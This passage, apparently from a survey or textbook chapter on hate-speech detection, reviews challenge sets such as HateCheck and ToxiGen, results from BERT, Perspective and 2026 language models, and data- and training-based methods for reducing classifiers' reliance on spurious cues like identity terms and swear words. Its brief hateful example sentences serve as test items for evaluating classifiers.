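The researchers listed 59 abilities that a classifier should have. They dropped those that require context beyond a single English text and those without an agreed right answer, such as judging jokes. They kept 29 and wrote a separate "functional test" for each. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and 11 contain acceptable sentences that resemble them.

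The researchers wrote 3,901 sentences, most of them by filling 460 templates with slurs or the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and their agreement was almost perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). For 22 sentences, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other sentence made from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

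They tested four classifiers in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT models, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues and the other on tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. The others were Perspective's score for attacks on identity and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The results are dated, but they show what a typical classifier of the time had learned. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classified correctly.

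| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Acceptable | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Acceptable | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Acceptable | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
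| Reclaimed slurs | Acceptable | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Acceptable | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive mentions of a group | Acceptable | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless swearing | Acceptable | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful sentences | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All acceptable sentences | Acceptable | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

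Perspective caught nearly every plain expression of hate but wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences that negated a hateful statement. The two BERT models had the same fault. Both had a macro F1 of about 70 on held-out tweets, but that score did not show where they failed.

SiftNinja's results show why the acceptable sentences need hateful counterparts. It got 96% of the negated sentences right, but only because it flagged very few sentences of any kind. Calling every sentence hateful would also produce a misleadingly high score, since it would be right 69% of the time, more often than either BERT model (63% and 60%).

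The BERT models probably did well on harmless swearing because the researchers had merged the "offensive" and "abusive" tweets into the non-hateful class, so thousands of the training tweets labelled non-hateful contained swear words.

The two BERT models failed on different reclaimed slurs. The one trained on Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' data classified 17 of 19 sentences with the reclaimed form of the n-word as non-hateful, but none of those with "queer" or two other slurs for gay people. The one trained on Founta and colleagues' data classified all 19 sentences with the n-word as hateful and 73% of those with "queer" as non-hateful. This fits the earlier finding that the "hateful" label in Founta and colleagues' dataset is closely tied to the n-word. The two models have the same architecture, so their training data probably caused the difference.

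### Other languages and emoji

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Italian. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and produced 36,582 cases. The new tests leave out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of these languages.

The researchers then tested a multilingual model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data. In Italian, its macro F1 was 76.3 on held-out tweets, but it correctly classified only 34% of the negated hate and 38% of the quoted hate. Accuracy on negated hate was below 50% in all ten languages, so this weakness is not limited to English datasets. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, because the sentences differ.

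*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, March 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws to choose the groups, so the Philippine and Vietnamese versions include people living with HIV. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 12 models, with F1 scores from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Models without extra training on hate speech did worst on counter-speech, and negated hate was also difficult.

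Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, wrote 3,930 short statements to test whether classifiers detect hate expressed with emoji. They edited many of the hateful statements by replacing the group with something like accountants or spiders, reversing the sentiment, or replacing the emoji with words. Perspective detected 14% of the hateful statements when an emoji stood for the group and 98% when words named the group.

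Perspective caught 94% of threats in which an emoji, such as a knife, replaced the verb. When edits replaced the threatening emoji with a friendly one, it still wrongly flagged 80% of the statements. Kirk and colleagues conclude that its predictions depended on the group's name rather than the emoji.

### Test sentences written by language models

Templates are repetitive, and a single template cannot express the different stereotypes people hold about different groups, so some researchers have used language models to write test sentences.

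*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups, generated by GPT-3. Each prompt gave the model either harmless or subtly hateful sentences about a group, and GPT-3 generated similar ones. About half of the statements about each group came from each kind of prompt, so the group's name does not predict the label. About 98% of the statements contain no swear word or slur, so ToxiGen consists mainly of implicit abuse and harmless mentions.

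For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers also used a classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier would get wrong. At each step, the program preferred next words with a high value of

½ log P(word | text so far) + ½ log P(wrong label | text with that word).

The first term keeps the sentence fluent. After a hateful prompt, the wrong label is "acceptable", so the second term favours sentences that the classifier would give that label. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. In a trial with 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the steered sentences, compared with 16.8% of the unsteered ones.

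Most of ToxiGen's labels come from the prompt rather than a human reader, which is the dataset's main weakness. In the same trial, annotators judged only 67.7% of the unsteered sentences from toxic prompts to be toxic, and 40.3% of the steered ones, because steering towards the "acceptable" label had often made the sentence acceptable. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore had people label a separate test set of 792 statements.

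ToxiGen may also have artefacts. Training on it raised HateBERT's ROC AUC on the human-labelled ToxiGen statements from 0.57 to 0.96. On three datasets of human-written text, the scores rose less, from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. The training evidently helped HateBERT detect implicit abuse, but much of the gain seems specific to GPT-3's sentences or ToxiGen's choice of topics.

*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) keeps the structure of HateCheck but has new sentences, written by GPT-3.5, for 24 of the 29 tests. A second model filtered out sentences that did not fit the intended test, leaving 4,731. Annotators checked part of the set and agreed with the hateful or acceptable label for 93% of the sentences they checked.

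GPT-3.5 wrote poor test sentences about slurs. Asked for a harmless word that looks like a slur against trans people, it wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" It also wrote a call to eradicate heterosexuals as an example of abuse against an unprotected group, which should count as acceptable, but HateCheck's definition covers people of any sexual orientation. Similarly, native speakers who checked a sample of the machine-written sentences in SEAHateCheck found that only 47% to 70%, depending on the language, tested what they were meant to.

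Tests with the new sentences did show that results on templates depend on the templates' style. HateBERT did worse on GPT-HateCheck than on HateCheck in ten of the 13 tests for hateful sentences, but better in seven of the 11 for acceptable ones, because it gave HateCheck's sentences higher hate scores whatever their label. Acceptable sentences had an average score of 0.63 in HateCheck and 0.36 in GPT-HateCheck. A classifier's error rates on blunt, nine-word sentences like HateCheck's may therefore be quite different from those on other text.

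More varied sentences also let researchers look for cues that templates do not isolate. In their study of identity terms, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the emotions in GPT-HateCheck. They found that classifiers often mistook acceptable posts for hateful ones when the posts expressed a negative emotion, such as sadness about hate speech or disapproval of it.

### Scores of recent models

Some language models still often mistook counter-speech for hate in 2025. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of HateCheck's sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

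Newer models do much better on HateCheck. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences, was between 95% and 97%. By the same measure, Perspective scored 69% in 2020 and the two BERT models 56% and 57%. Like the older models, MiniMax wrongly flagged some sentences that quote hate to condemn it, 27 out of 173. Some of its explanations mentioned the quotation but still gave the repeated phrase as the problem.

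High averages also hid a difference between groups. Wang and Song compared 325 hateful templates, each with a version for all seven groups. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 sentences about women (9.2%) but, on average, about 0.9% of the same sentences about other groups. DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 percentage points. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly reduce either gap.

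Wang and Song conclude that these models apply a different standard to women, but part of the gap may be reasonable. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion, so a threat against "that woman" is weaker evidence of hatred towards a group. This cannot justify all the errors, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

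### What a failure or a pass proves

Some apparent shortcuts result from how the test is built. On HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On templates that exist for every group, the gap was 3.6 points. Comparing the raw averages would therefore overestimate the effect of merely mentioning Black people.

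HateCheck's definition of hate speech can also cause apparent failures. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, and 24 of these were abuse that does not target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful, but a site that bans all personal abuse would want to remove them.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it has a general ability. A short test may not show even that. HateCheck has only 30 sentences with harmless words that look like slurs, and a classifier that gets 5% of such sentences wrong has about a 21% chance of getting all 30 right (0.95³⁰). The tests also leave out conversations, images and new slang.

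HateCheck's sentences and labels are freely available online, so language models' training data may include them. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers add similar sentences to their training data, which could fix a weakness but would make the same test less informative. In the 24 shared errors, all four 2026 models contradicted the labels, which is weak evidence that they had not simply memorised them. Testing the models on newly written sentences of the same kinds would give stronger evidence.

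High scores also do not carry over to real posts, as Tonneau and colleagues found with random tweets, partly because hate is rare in real posts. Suppose a classifier had a 4% error rate on both hateful and acceptable posts, similar to the 2026 models' results on HateCheck. If 0.7% of posts were hateful, only about one in seven of its flags would be correct. The real share could be higher, because most acceptable posts are easier to classify than HateCheck's, or lower, because real hate is often less obvious.

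Challenge sets are meant to find specific weaknesses and are poorly suited to estimating a classifier's performance. Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck for this purpose, to be used alongside tests on real posts, and they consider inflated claims based on its scores a misuse. Kirk and colleagues describe their emoji tests as a minimum standard. A classifier that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" has a fault that its developers should know about, even if few people write that sentence.

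Challenge sets do not measure how often a classifier's errors on counter-speech and negation will affect users, which depends on how common such posts are on a particular site. They also cannot establish what causes the errors. A classifier may fail on negated hate because its training data contained too few examples or because the model cannot represent negation well. To find out which, researchers can add examples of negated hate to the training data and test the retrained classifier on different sentences.

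## Reducing shortcuts by changing the training data

Developers who suspect a shortcut can add, remove or rewrite training comments until the cue no longer predicts the label. In the hypothetical dataset described earlier, the word "gay" occurs in 60 toxic comments and 40 acceptable ones, and 9.5% of the comments without the word are toxic. Adding about 530 acceptable comments with the word would lower the toxic share of comments containing it to 9.5% too. Removing 56 of the 60 toxic comments would have almost the same effect, but would leave the classifier with very few examples of abuse against gay people. A developer could also replace the word with a placeholder, but this hides whom a comment is about.

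Any of these changes can create a new artefact, so developers cannot assume that breaking the known correlations leaves no others. If the 530 extra comments all came from encyclopedia articles, like the passages that Dixon and colleagues added, formal prose would become a sign that a text about gay people is acceptable.

### Sampling without keywords

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, replaced keyword searches with pooling, a method from research on search engines. They began with a large random sample of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier scored it above a threshold, and they labelled a random selection of tweets from the pool. Lowering the threshold makes the tweets more varied but reduces the share that is hateful.

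In the final set of about 5,000 tweets, 14.1% were hateful, far more than in a random sample. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a list of hate terms, there were 14.6 without one, compared with 10.4 in Founta and colleagues' dataset. Rahman and colleagues report zero for four datasets built from searches, but this is doubtful for Waseem and Hovy's dataset, since one of their search terms was the name of a cooking programme.

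Listed words still predicted the label after pooling. In the test set, 18.7% of tweets with a listed word were hateful, compared with 4.9% of tweets without one. BERT found only four of the 15 hateful tweets without a listed word, though 15 is too few for a reliable estimate. Pooling also depends on classifiers trained on older datasets, so it will miss any kind of hate that none of them can detect. The researchers trained and tested only on their own dataset, so it is unclear whether pooling reduces reliance on shortcuts.

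Active learning depends less on older datasets. It starts by training a classifier on a few labelled posts, then has people label the post the classifier scores as most likely to be hateful, and retrains. In a simulation, this method found about 80% of the hateful tweets in the pooled dataset after half of the labelling. But the simulation used only tweets that pooling had already selected, so it could not show whether active learning finds hate that pooling misses.

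A cap on posts per author addresses a different artefact, the habits of a few prolific abusers. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports that nine users wrote all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Because one of them wrote at least 96%, a cap of 50 tweets per author would leave at most about 130 of the roughly 1,970 racist tweets, and researchers would have to find other authors. Rahman and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a random sample. Only seven of their 9,534 authors contributed more than two tweets.

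### Masking words

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tested the effect of hiding misleading words during training. They used posts from Reddit, Gab, the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and Founta and colleagues' Twitter dataset. They chose datasets whose creators had mostly avoided searching for posts by keyword or author.

For each platform, they calculated the PMI between the hateful label and every token (a word or part of a word). They rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1, took logarithms and averaged them across the platforms. Two annotators then labelled each of the 200 highest-ranking tokens as potentially hateful ("authentic") or not ("spurious"), and marked whether it referred to a minority identity.

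| | Identity-related | Not identity-related |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Slurs against particular groups | "hate", "stupid", "kill", "filthy" |
| Spurious | "jews", "women", "muslim", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids", "yeah" |

The researchers trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: deleting the spurious tokens, replacing them all with one placeholder (masking), and keeping only the third of the training posts on which the model's predictions had fluctuated most (filtering). The table gives average macro F1 and the false positive rate on posts that contain a spurious identity word.

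| Training data | Macro F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Filtered | 71.5 | 18.5% | 62.9 | 26.0% |
| Identity words deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity words masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious tokens deleted | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
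| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity words halved false positives on other platforms, but no treatment raised average macro F1 on those platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that fairness is easier to improve than robustness, and that improving one can harm the other. Filtering made both fairness and robustness worse on average. An earlier study by Zhou and others found mixed results for filtering on Twitter data.

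Masking probably works better than deletion because the classifier can associate hate with the placeholder, which never appears in the test posts. If researchers delete "jews" from hateful posts instead, the classifier can start using the surrounding words as cues.

Masking probably makes the classifier miss more hate speech, since macro F1 fell even though there were fewer false alarms. Part of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from flagging fewer posts of every kind. The researchers did not test whether raising the ordinary classifier's threshold would have a similar effect. Identity words are also useful evidence on all four platforms, because hate speech usually has to indicate its target.

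The choice of tokens may explain why masking the other spurious tokens had so little effect. The list includes "genocide", "murdered" and "burn", which can be evidence of hate, and word endings such as "-ing". Averaging across platforms also lowered the rank of cues specific to one platform, the cues most likely to fail elsewhere. The retweet marker "rt", for example, had the third-highest PMI on Twitter but is not on the final list.

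### Counterfactual pairs

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that, unlike masking, doesn't require researchers to identify a cue first. People edit a text just enough to reverse its label, and the model trains on both versions, which form a counterfactual pair. For example, someone could change "I hate the immigrants on my street" to "I love the immigrants on my street". "Immigrants" and "street" now appear once under each label, so neither word predicts the label.

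The result depends on which words people edit. Changing "immigrants" to "potholes" also makes the sentence acceptable, but that pair suggests that mentioning immigrants makes a sentence hateful.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this problem with a linear model. In a small version of it, the label is +1 or −1, and each of three features equals the label plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Two features are genuine evidence, such as insults and threats. The third is spurious, such as a topic, and on new data it is pure noise. Least-squares regression gives these results:

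| Features that people edit | Weight on insults | Weight on threats | Weight on topic | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Insults and threats | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Insults only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Editing both genuine features, insults and threats, removes the shortcut and lowers the error. If people edit only the insults, threats appear equally often under both labels, so the model uses neither threats nor the topic and makes more errors than a model trained without edits. Joshi and He found a similar pattern in natural language inference. A model trained on pairs made by inserting words was 67.8% accurate on pairs made by replacing words, compared with 75.2% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

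Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested counterfactual pairs for detecting sexism and hate speech. They replaced part of the original training data with edited posts and tested the classifiers on tweets from other datasets that mention gender or identity, and on HateCheck. These are the results for BERT, before and after the change:

| Task | Test | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Share of hateful or sexist posts missed |
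|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Tweets with identity words | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism | Tweets with gendered words | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism | HateCheck, sentences about women | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four tests, BERT caught more abuse but also flagged more acceptable posts. Sen and colleagues attribute these false positives mainly to edits that change gendered or identity words. Classifiers trained on such edits had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds, such as inserted negations, reduced false positives without lowering F1.

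In the tests on real tweets, misses fell by more than false alarms rose, so the pairs did more than make BERT flag posts more readily. A higher threshold might have removed some of the extra false alarms, but the researchers did not test this. In the one test where false alarms fell, most of the edits to the training posts changed emotional words, which probably taught BERT to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

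### Writing posts to fool the classifier

The hate speech pairs in that experiment came from *Learning from the Worst*, by Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020). They asked trained annotators to write posts that a classifier would get wrong, retrained the classifier on those posts, and repeated the process over four rounds. Other annotators checked the labels. The resulting Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of which are hateful.

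In the first round, annotators used their own ideas to fool a RoBERTa model trained on 11 earlier datasets. In the second, they worked from a list of known weaknesses. In the third and fourth, they adapted material from real hate sites, and in the fourth each annotator focused on one target group. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that reversed the label of another entry.

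| Training data | Share of the next round's entries misclassified | Macro F1 on round 4 test entries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| With round 1 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| With rounds 1 to 3 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

Adding the first round's entries made no difference on the round 4 test, while adding the second round's raised macro F1 by 14 points. The improvement may come from the minimal edits, the list of weaknesses or the more balanced labels, all of which were new in the second round. The researchers also gave these entries 100 times their normal weight in training.

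Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. This gain overstates the general improvement, because the list of weaknesses given to annotators resembled HateCheck's tests. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged this and found 21 entries that matched HateCheck sentences apart from capital letters and punctuation.

Tonneau and colleagues later tested the last classifier on ordinary tweets. Its average precision was 98.7% on HateCheck, higher than Perspective's 95.1%, but only 4.2% on random English tweets, where Perspective had 10.1%. On a separate sample from the United States, the figures were 3.1% and 12.3%. Because both systems scored the same tweets, the rarity of hate cannot explain why Perspective did better. A gap in coverage may explain part of the difference. Political groups were common targets in the random tweets, but none of the ten groups that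 the annotators attacked most often was political.

The method is also expensive. It needed 20 annotators working flexible hours over four months at £16 an hour, experts to review disputed entries, and a website that could run the classifier while people typed.

### Balanced synthetic data

Even people who try to vary their examples tend to repeat familiar stereotypes, such as comparing Muslims to terrorists. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, used language models to write posts in which such combinations are no more common than any others. They started with PLEAD, a set of 3,535 posts from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset in which annotators had marked the role of each phrase, such as the target, a threat or a dehumanising comparison.

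The researchers combined these phrases so that every target appeared equally often with every kind of attack, and every attack appeared equally often in each class of post. A phrase such as "are terrorists" can appear in an acceptable post if the writer rejects the claim or the target is not a protected group. Vicuna, an open language model, drafted the posts and GPT-3.5 revised them, resulting in about 364,000 posts.

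To test the method, the researchers built TARGET, a benchmark with eight tests of about 1,000 posts each. Four tests cover attacks on people:

1. New targets with familiar attacks.
2. Familiar targets with new attacks.
3. Familiar targets and attacks with a new phrase rejecting the attack.
4. New targets with new attacks.

The other four follow the same pattern for hateful organisations or ideologies and expressions of support for hate crimes.

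Calabrese and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma (9 billion parameters) and LLaMA (8 billion). One version of each model predicted the class of a post directly. The other labelled the phrases in the post, and fixed rules then determined the class. They varied the share of synthetic posts in the training data but kept the total number of posts the same. The table gives average scores on TARGET in micro F1, which counts every post equally.

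| Synthetic share | Gemma, direct | Gemma, phrases | LLaMA, direct | LLaMA, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.2 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| 75% | 49.2 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| 90% | 51.5 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| 100% | 41.9 | 46.8 | 43.0 | 47.2 |

Replacing three-quarters of the real posts with synthetic ones improved every score by about three points. Some of this gain may come from the classifier learning the style of the posts, since the same two language models wrote both the synthetic training data and TARGET. An expert who checked 800 of the test posts found that only 76% had the correct class, so small differences between scores are hard to interpret.

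The effect on human-written posts depended on the method. With 75% synthetic data, the models that labelled phrases lost less than 2% on PLEAD's test set, but those that predicted the class directly lost 12%. In the balanced posts, no single phrase predicts the class, so a model that receives only the class label has little to learn from.

Balancing the phrases did not fix the existing problem with counter-speech, and the phrase-labelling models also got worse on the two tests in which the writer rejects hate. After training on synthetic data, these models recognised attacks in more contexts, but they also marked too many phrases, so the rules classified acceptable posts as hateful.

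### New correlations

Some of these projects created unexpected artefacts. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues noticed that annotators were reusing a template that paired a group's name with a negative attribute, partly to cover many groups and partly because the template had fooled the classifier. The many similar sentences gave the next classifier an easy rule to learn, so the researchers banned templates.

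They also found that the classifier did well on test entries by people who had written training entries, but much worse on entries by other people. It had apparently learned the habits of individual annotators, although the project was designed to remove simple cues. In response, the researchers took about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training entries.

Counterfactual pairs can strengthen the artefact they are meant to remove. In natural language inference data, negation words were already associated with contradictions, and editors often created contradictions by adding a negation. Joshi and He found that training on the pairs lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions. The same could happen in toxicity data if editors usually made hateful posts acceptable by adding "not".

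Researchers need to look for artefacts again after changing a dataset. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that every published dataset include a list of the tokens most strongly associated with each label, along with the label's definition and the method used to compute the list. The list would reveal an excess of negations or group names, but not an annotator's style. Style is easier to detect by testing on posts from people who did not contribute to the training data.

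## Reducing shortcuts by changing the training method

Developers can also leave the data as they are and change how the model learns from them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model will use any cue that lowers it. The alternatives either make particular cues less useful or give more weight to comments where those cues fail. Most require the developer to know in advance which words or groups the cues involve.

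### Penalising the importance of identity terms

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty to the loss that grows with the importance a model gives to identity terms. To measure a word's importance, they mask it and record how much the model's score for hate falls. They repeat this while a language model varies the surrounding words, then average the results:

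φ(w) = average of [s(post) − s(post with w masked)]

total loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

Here *s* is the difference between the model's raw scores for "hate" and "not hate", the sum covers every listed identity term in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. φ measures the effect of the word by itself because the surrounding words vary. A model can give "Muslim" no importance on its own and still react to a hateful phrase that contains it.

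The method needs a list of terms. Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 from the most heavily weighted words in a simple classifier trained on the Gab Hate Corpus. They then trained BERT on the corpus and ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms, assuming that none were hateful.

| Training method | F1 on Gab posts | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% |
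| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty and deletion both removed more than half of the false alarms, but the penalty lowered F1 by about one point and deletion lowered it by more than four. News articles are an easy test, though, because they differ from Gab posts in many ways besides their use of identity terms.

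The penalty also changed how words ranked by importance. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while "infection" and "poisoned" rose into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned more about dehumanising language. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20, and these could be new shortcuts.

Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, tried to remove information about identities from the model's internal representation of a comment. A second classifier learns to predict from this representation which of 24 identities the comment mentions, while the main model learns to make it fail. Each training step changes the main model's parameters θ as follows:

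θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the toxicity loss − λ × gradient of the identity loss)

The minus sign before λ moves the parameters towards a higher identity loss, and η is the step size. The method needs identity labels on the training comments, which Civil Comments has. Its F1 on toxic comments was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training and 0.55 for masking. But the masking was crude, because an automatic rule hid 751 different words, including "world" and "europe".

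Schäfer and colleagues report that their approach improved results on groups absent from the training data, but the improvement may not have come from removing identity information. The second classifier's F1 across the 24 identities was already only 0.07 with the ordinary model, and it fell to 0.05 after the correction. Either the ordinary model held little of this information or the second classifier, a single layer, was too weak to find it.

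### Training alongside a biased model

Another approach, called a product of experts, combines the main model with a second classifier whose only inputs are the suspected cues, such as the number of swear words in a post. During training, the developer multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to add up to 1, and calculates the loss from the result. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

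Suppose the biased classifier gives every post with a swear word a 90% chance of being toxic, and the main model gives it 50%. If the post is toxic, the combined probability of the correct label is 90% and the loss is 0.11, so the main model gains little by learning to associate swear words with toxicity. If the post is acceptable, the combined probability of the correct label is 10% and the loss is 2.30. The main model can reduce this loss only by finding other evidence that the post is acceptable.

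In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested a version called Learned-Mixin, in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the biased classifier on each post. An extra penalty keeps that weight from falling to zero. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about 86,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset, with "abusive" and "hateful" merged into one toxic class.

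They compared this with two ways of filtering the training data. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that such tweets contain shortcuts. DataMaps classes tweets as easy, ambiguous or hard by tracking the model's confidence in the correct label during training. Each filter kept a third of the tweets, so the researchers also trained on a random third for comparison.

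The last three columns of the table give false positive rates on tweets with harmless identity terms, with swear words, and in AAE. A dash means the researchers did not report the figure.

| Training | F1 on toxic tweets | Identity terms | Swear words | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Biased model using swear words | 85.6 | 14.0% | 43.7% | – |
| Biased model using swear words, slurs and identity terms | 86.9 | 11.2% | 44.6% | – |
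| Biased model using dialect | 92.3 | – | – | 16.1% |
| Random third | 92.2 | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.5 | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% |
| Hard third | 92.6 | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| Easy third | 91.9 | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% |

Training with a biased model reduced false positives on swearing the most, but the classifier still flagged more than 40% of acceptable tweets with swear words. The method also lowered F1 by five to seven points. When Zhou and colleagues added the biased classifier back at test time, overall accuracy returned to about 94%, matching ordinary training. The main model had evidently lost accuracy because it could no longer use swear words, which are good evidence of toxicity in this dataset. When the biased model used only swear words, false positives on identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, perhaps because the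 main model then relied more on other cues.

The researchers could not target identity terms alone. Only about 4% of the training tweets contained a harmless identity term, so a biased classifier given only these terms was 63% accurate and did little to steer the main model away from them. A product of experts is therefore least useful for cues that are rare in the dataset, even if they matter a great deal to the people they describe.

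Filtering kept F1 high and, in some versions, roughly halved false positives on identity terms, but it hardly changed false positives on swear words. A weaker correlation in the data did not reliably produce a less biased model. In the easy third of the data, the correlation between swear words and toxicity rose from 0.67 to 0.77, yet the model trained on it produced fewer false positives on swear words than the ordinary model.

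Results on another dataset are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. According to an appendix to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, training with a biased model on Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' tweets raised the false positive rate for swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%. These rates equal 7/11 and 8/11, so the difference could be a single tweet.

### Focusing on the worst-served groups

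Three other methods are meant to improve accuracy in the groups where a model does worst. For toxicity, researchers usually test them on the 16 groups of CivilComments-WILDS.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the largest average loss in any group:

loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 on 9,900 ordinary comments and 1.50 on 100 acceptable comments that mention gay people, while another has losses of 0.15 and 0.50. Ordinary training prefers the first model because its average loss is lower (0.114 compared with 0.154). Group DRO prefers the second because its loss on its worst group is lower (0.50 compared with 1.50). Group DRO needs a group label for every training comment, and *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that it can overfit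 small groups unless developers strongly regularize the model.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not need group labels on the training data. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training comments that model gets wrong, and trains a new model on data that repeat those comments several times. The idea is that these are mostly comments on which the first model's shortcuts fail. The researchers still use group labels on a smaller validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train the first model. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on a dataset of bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

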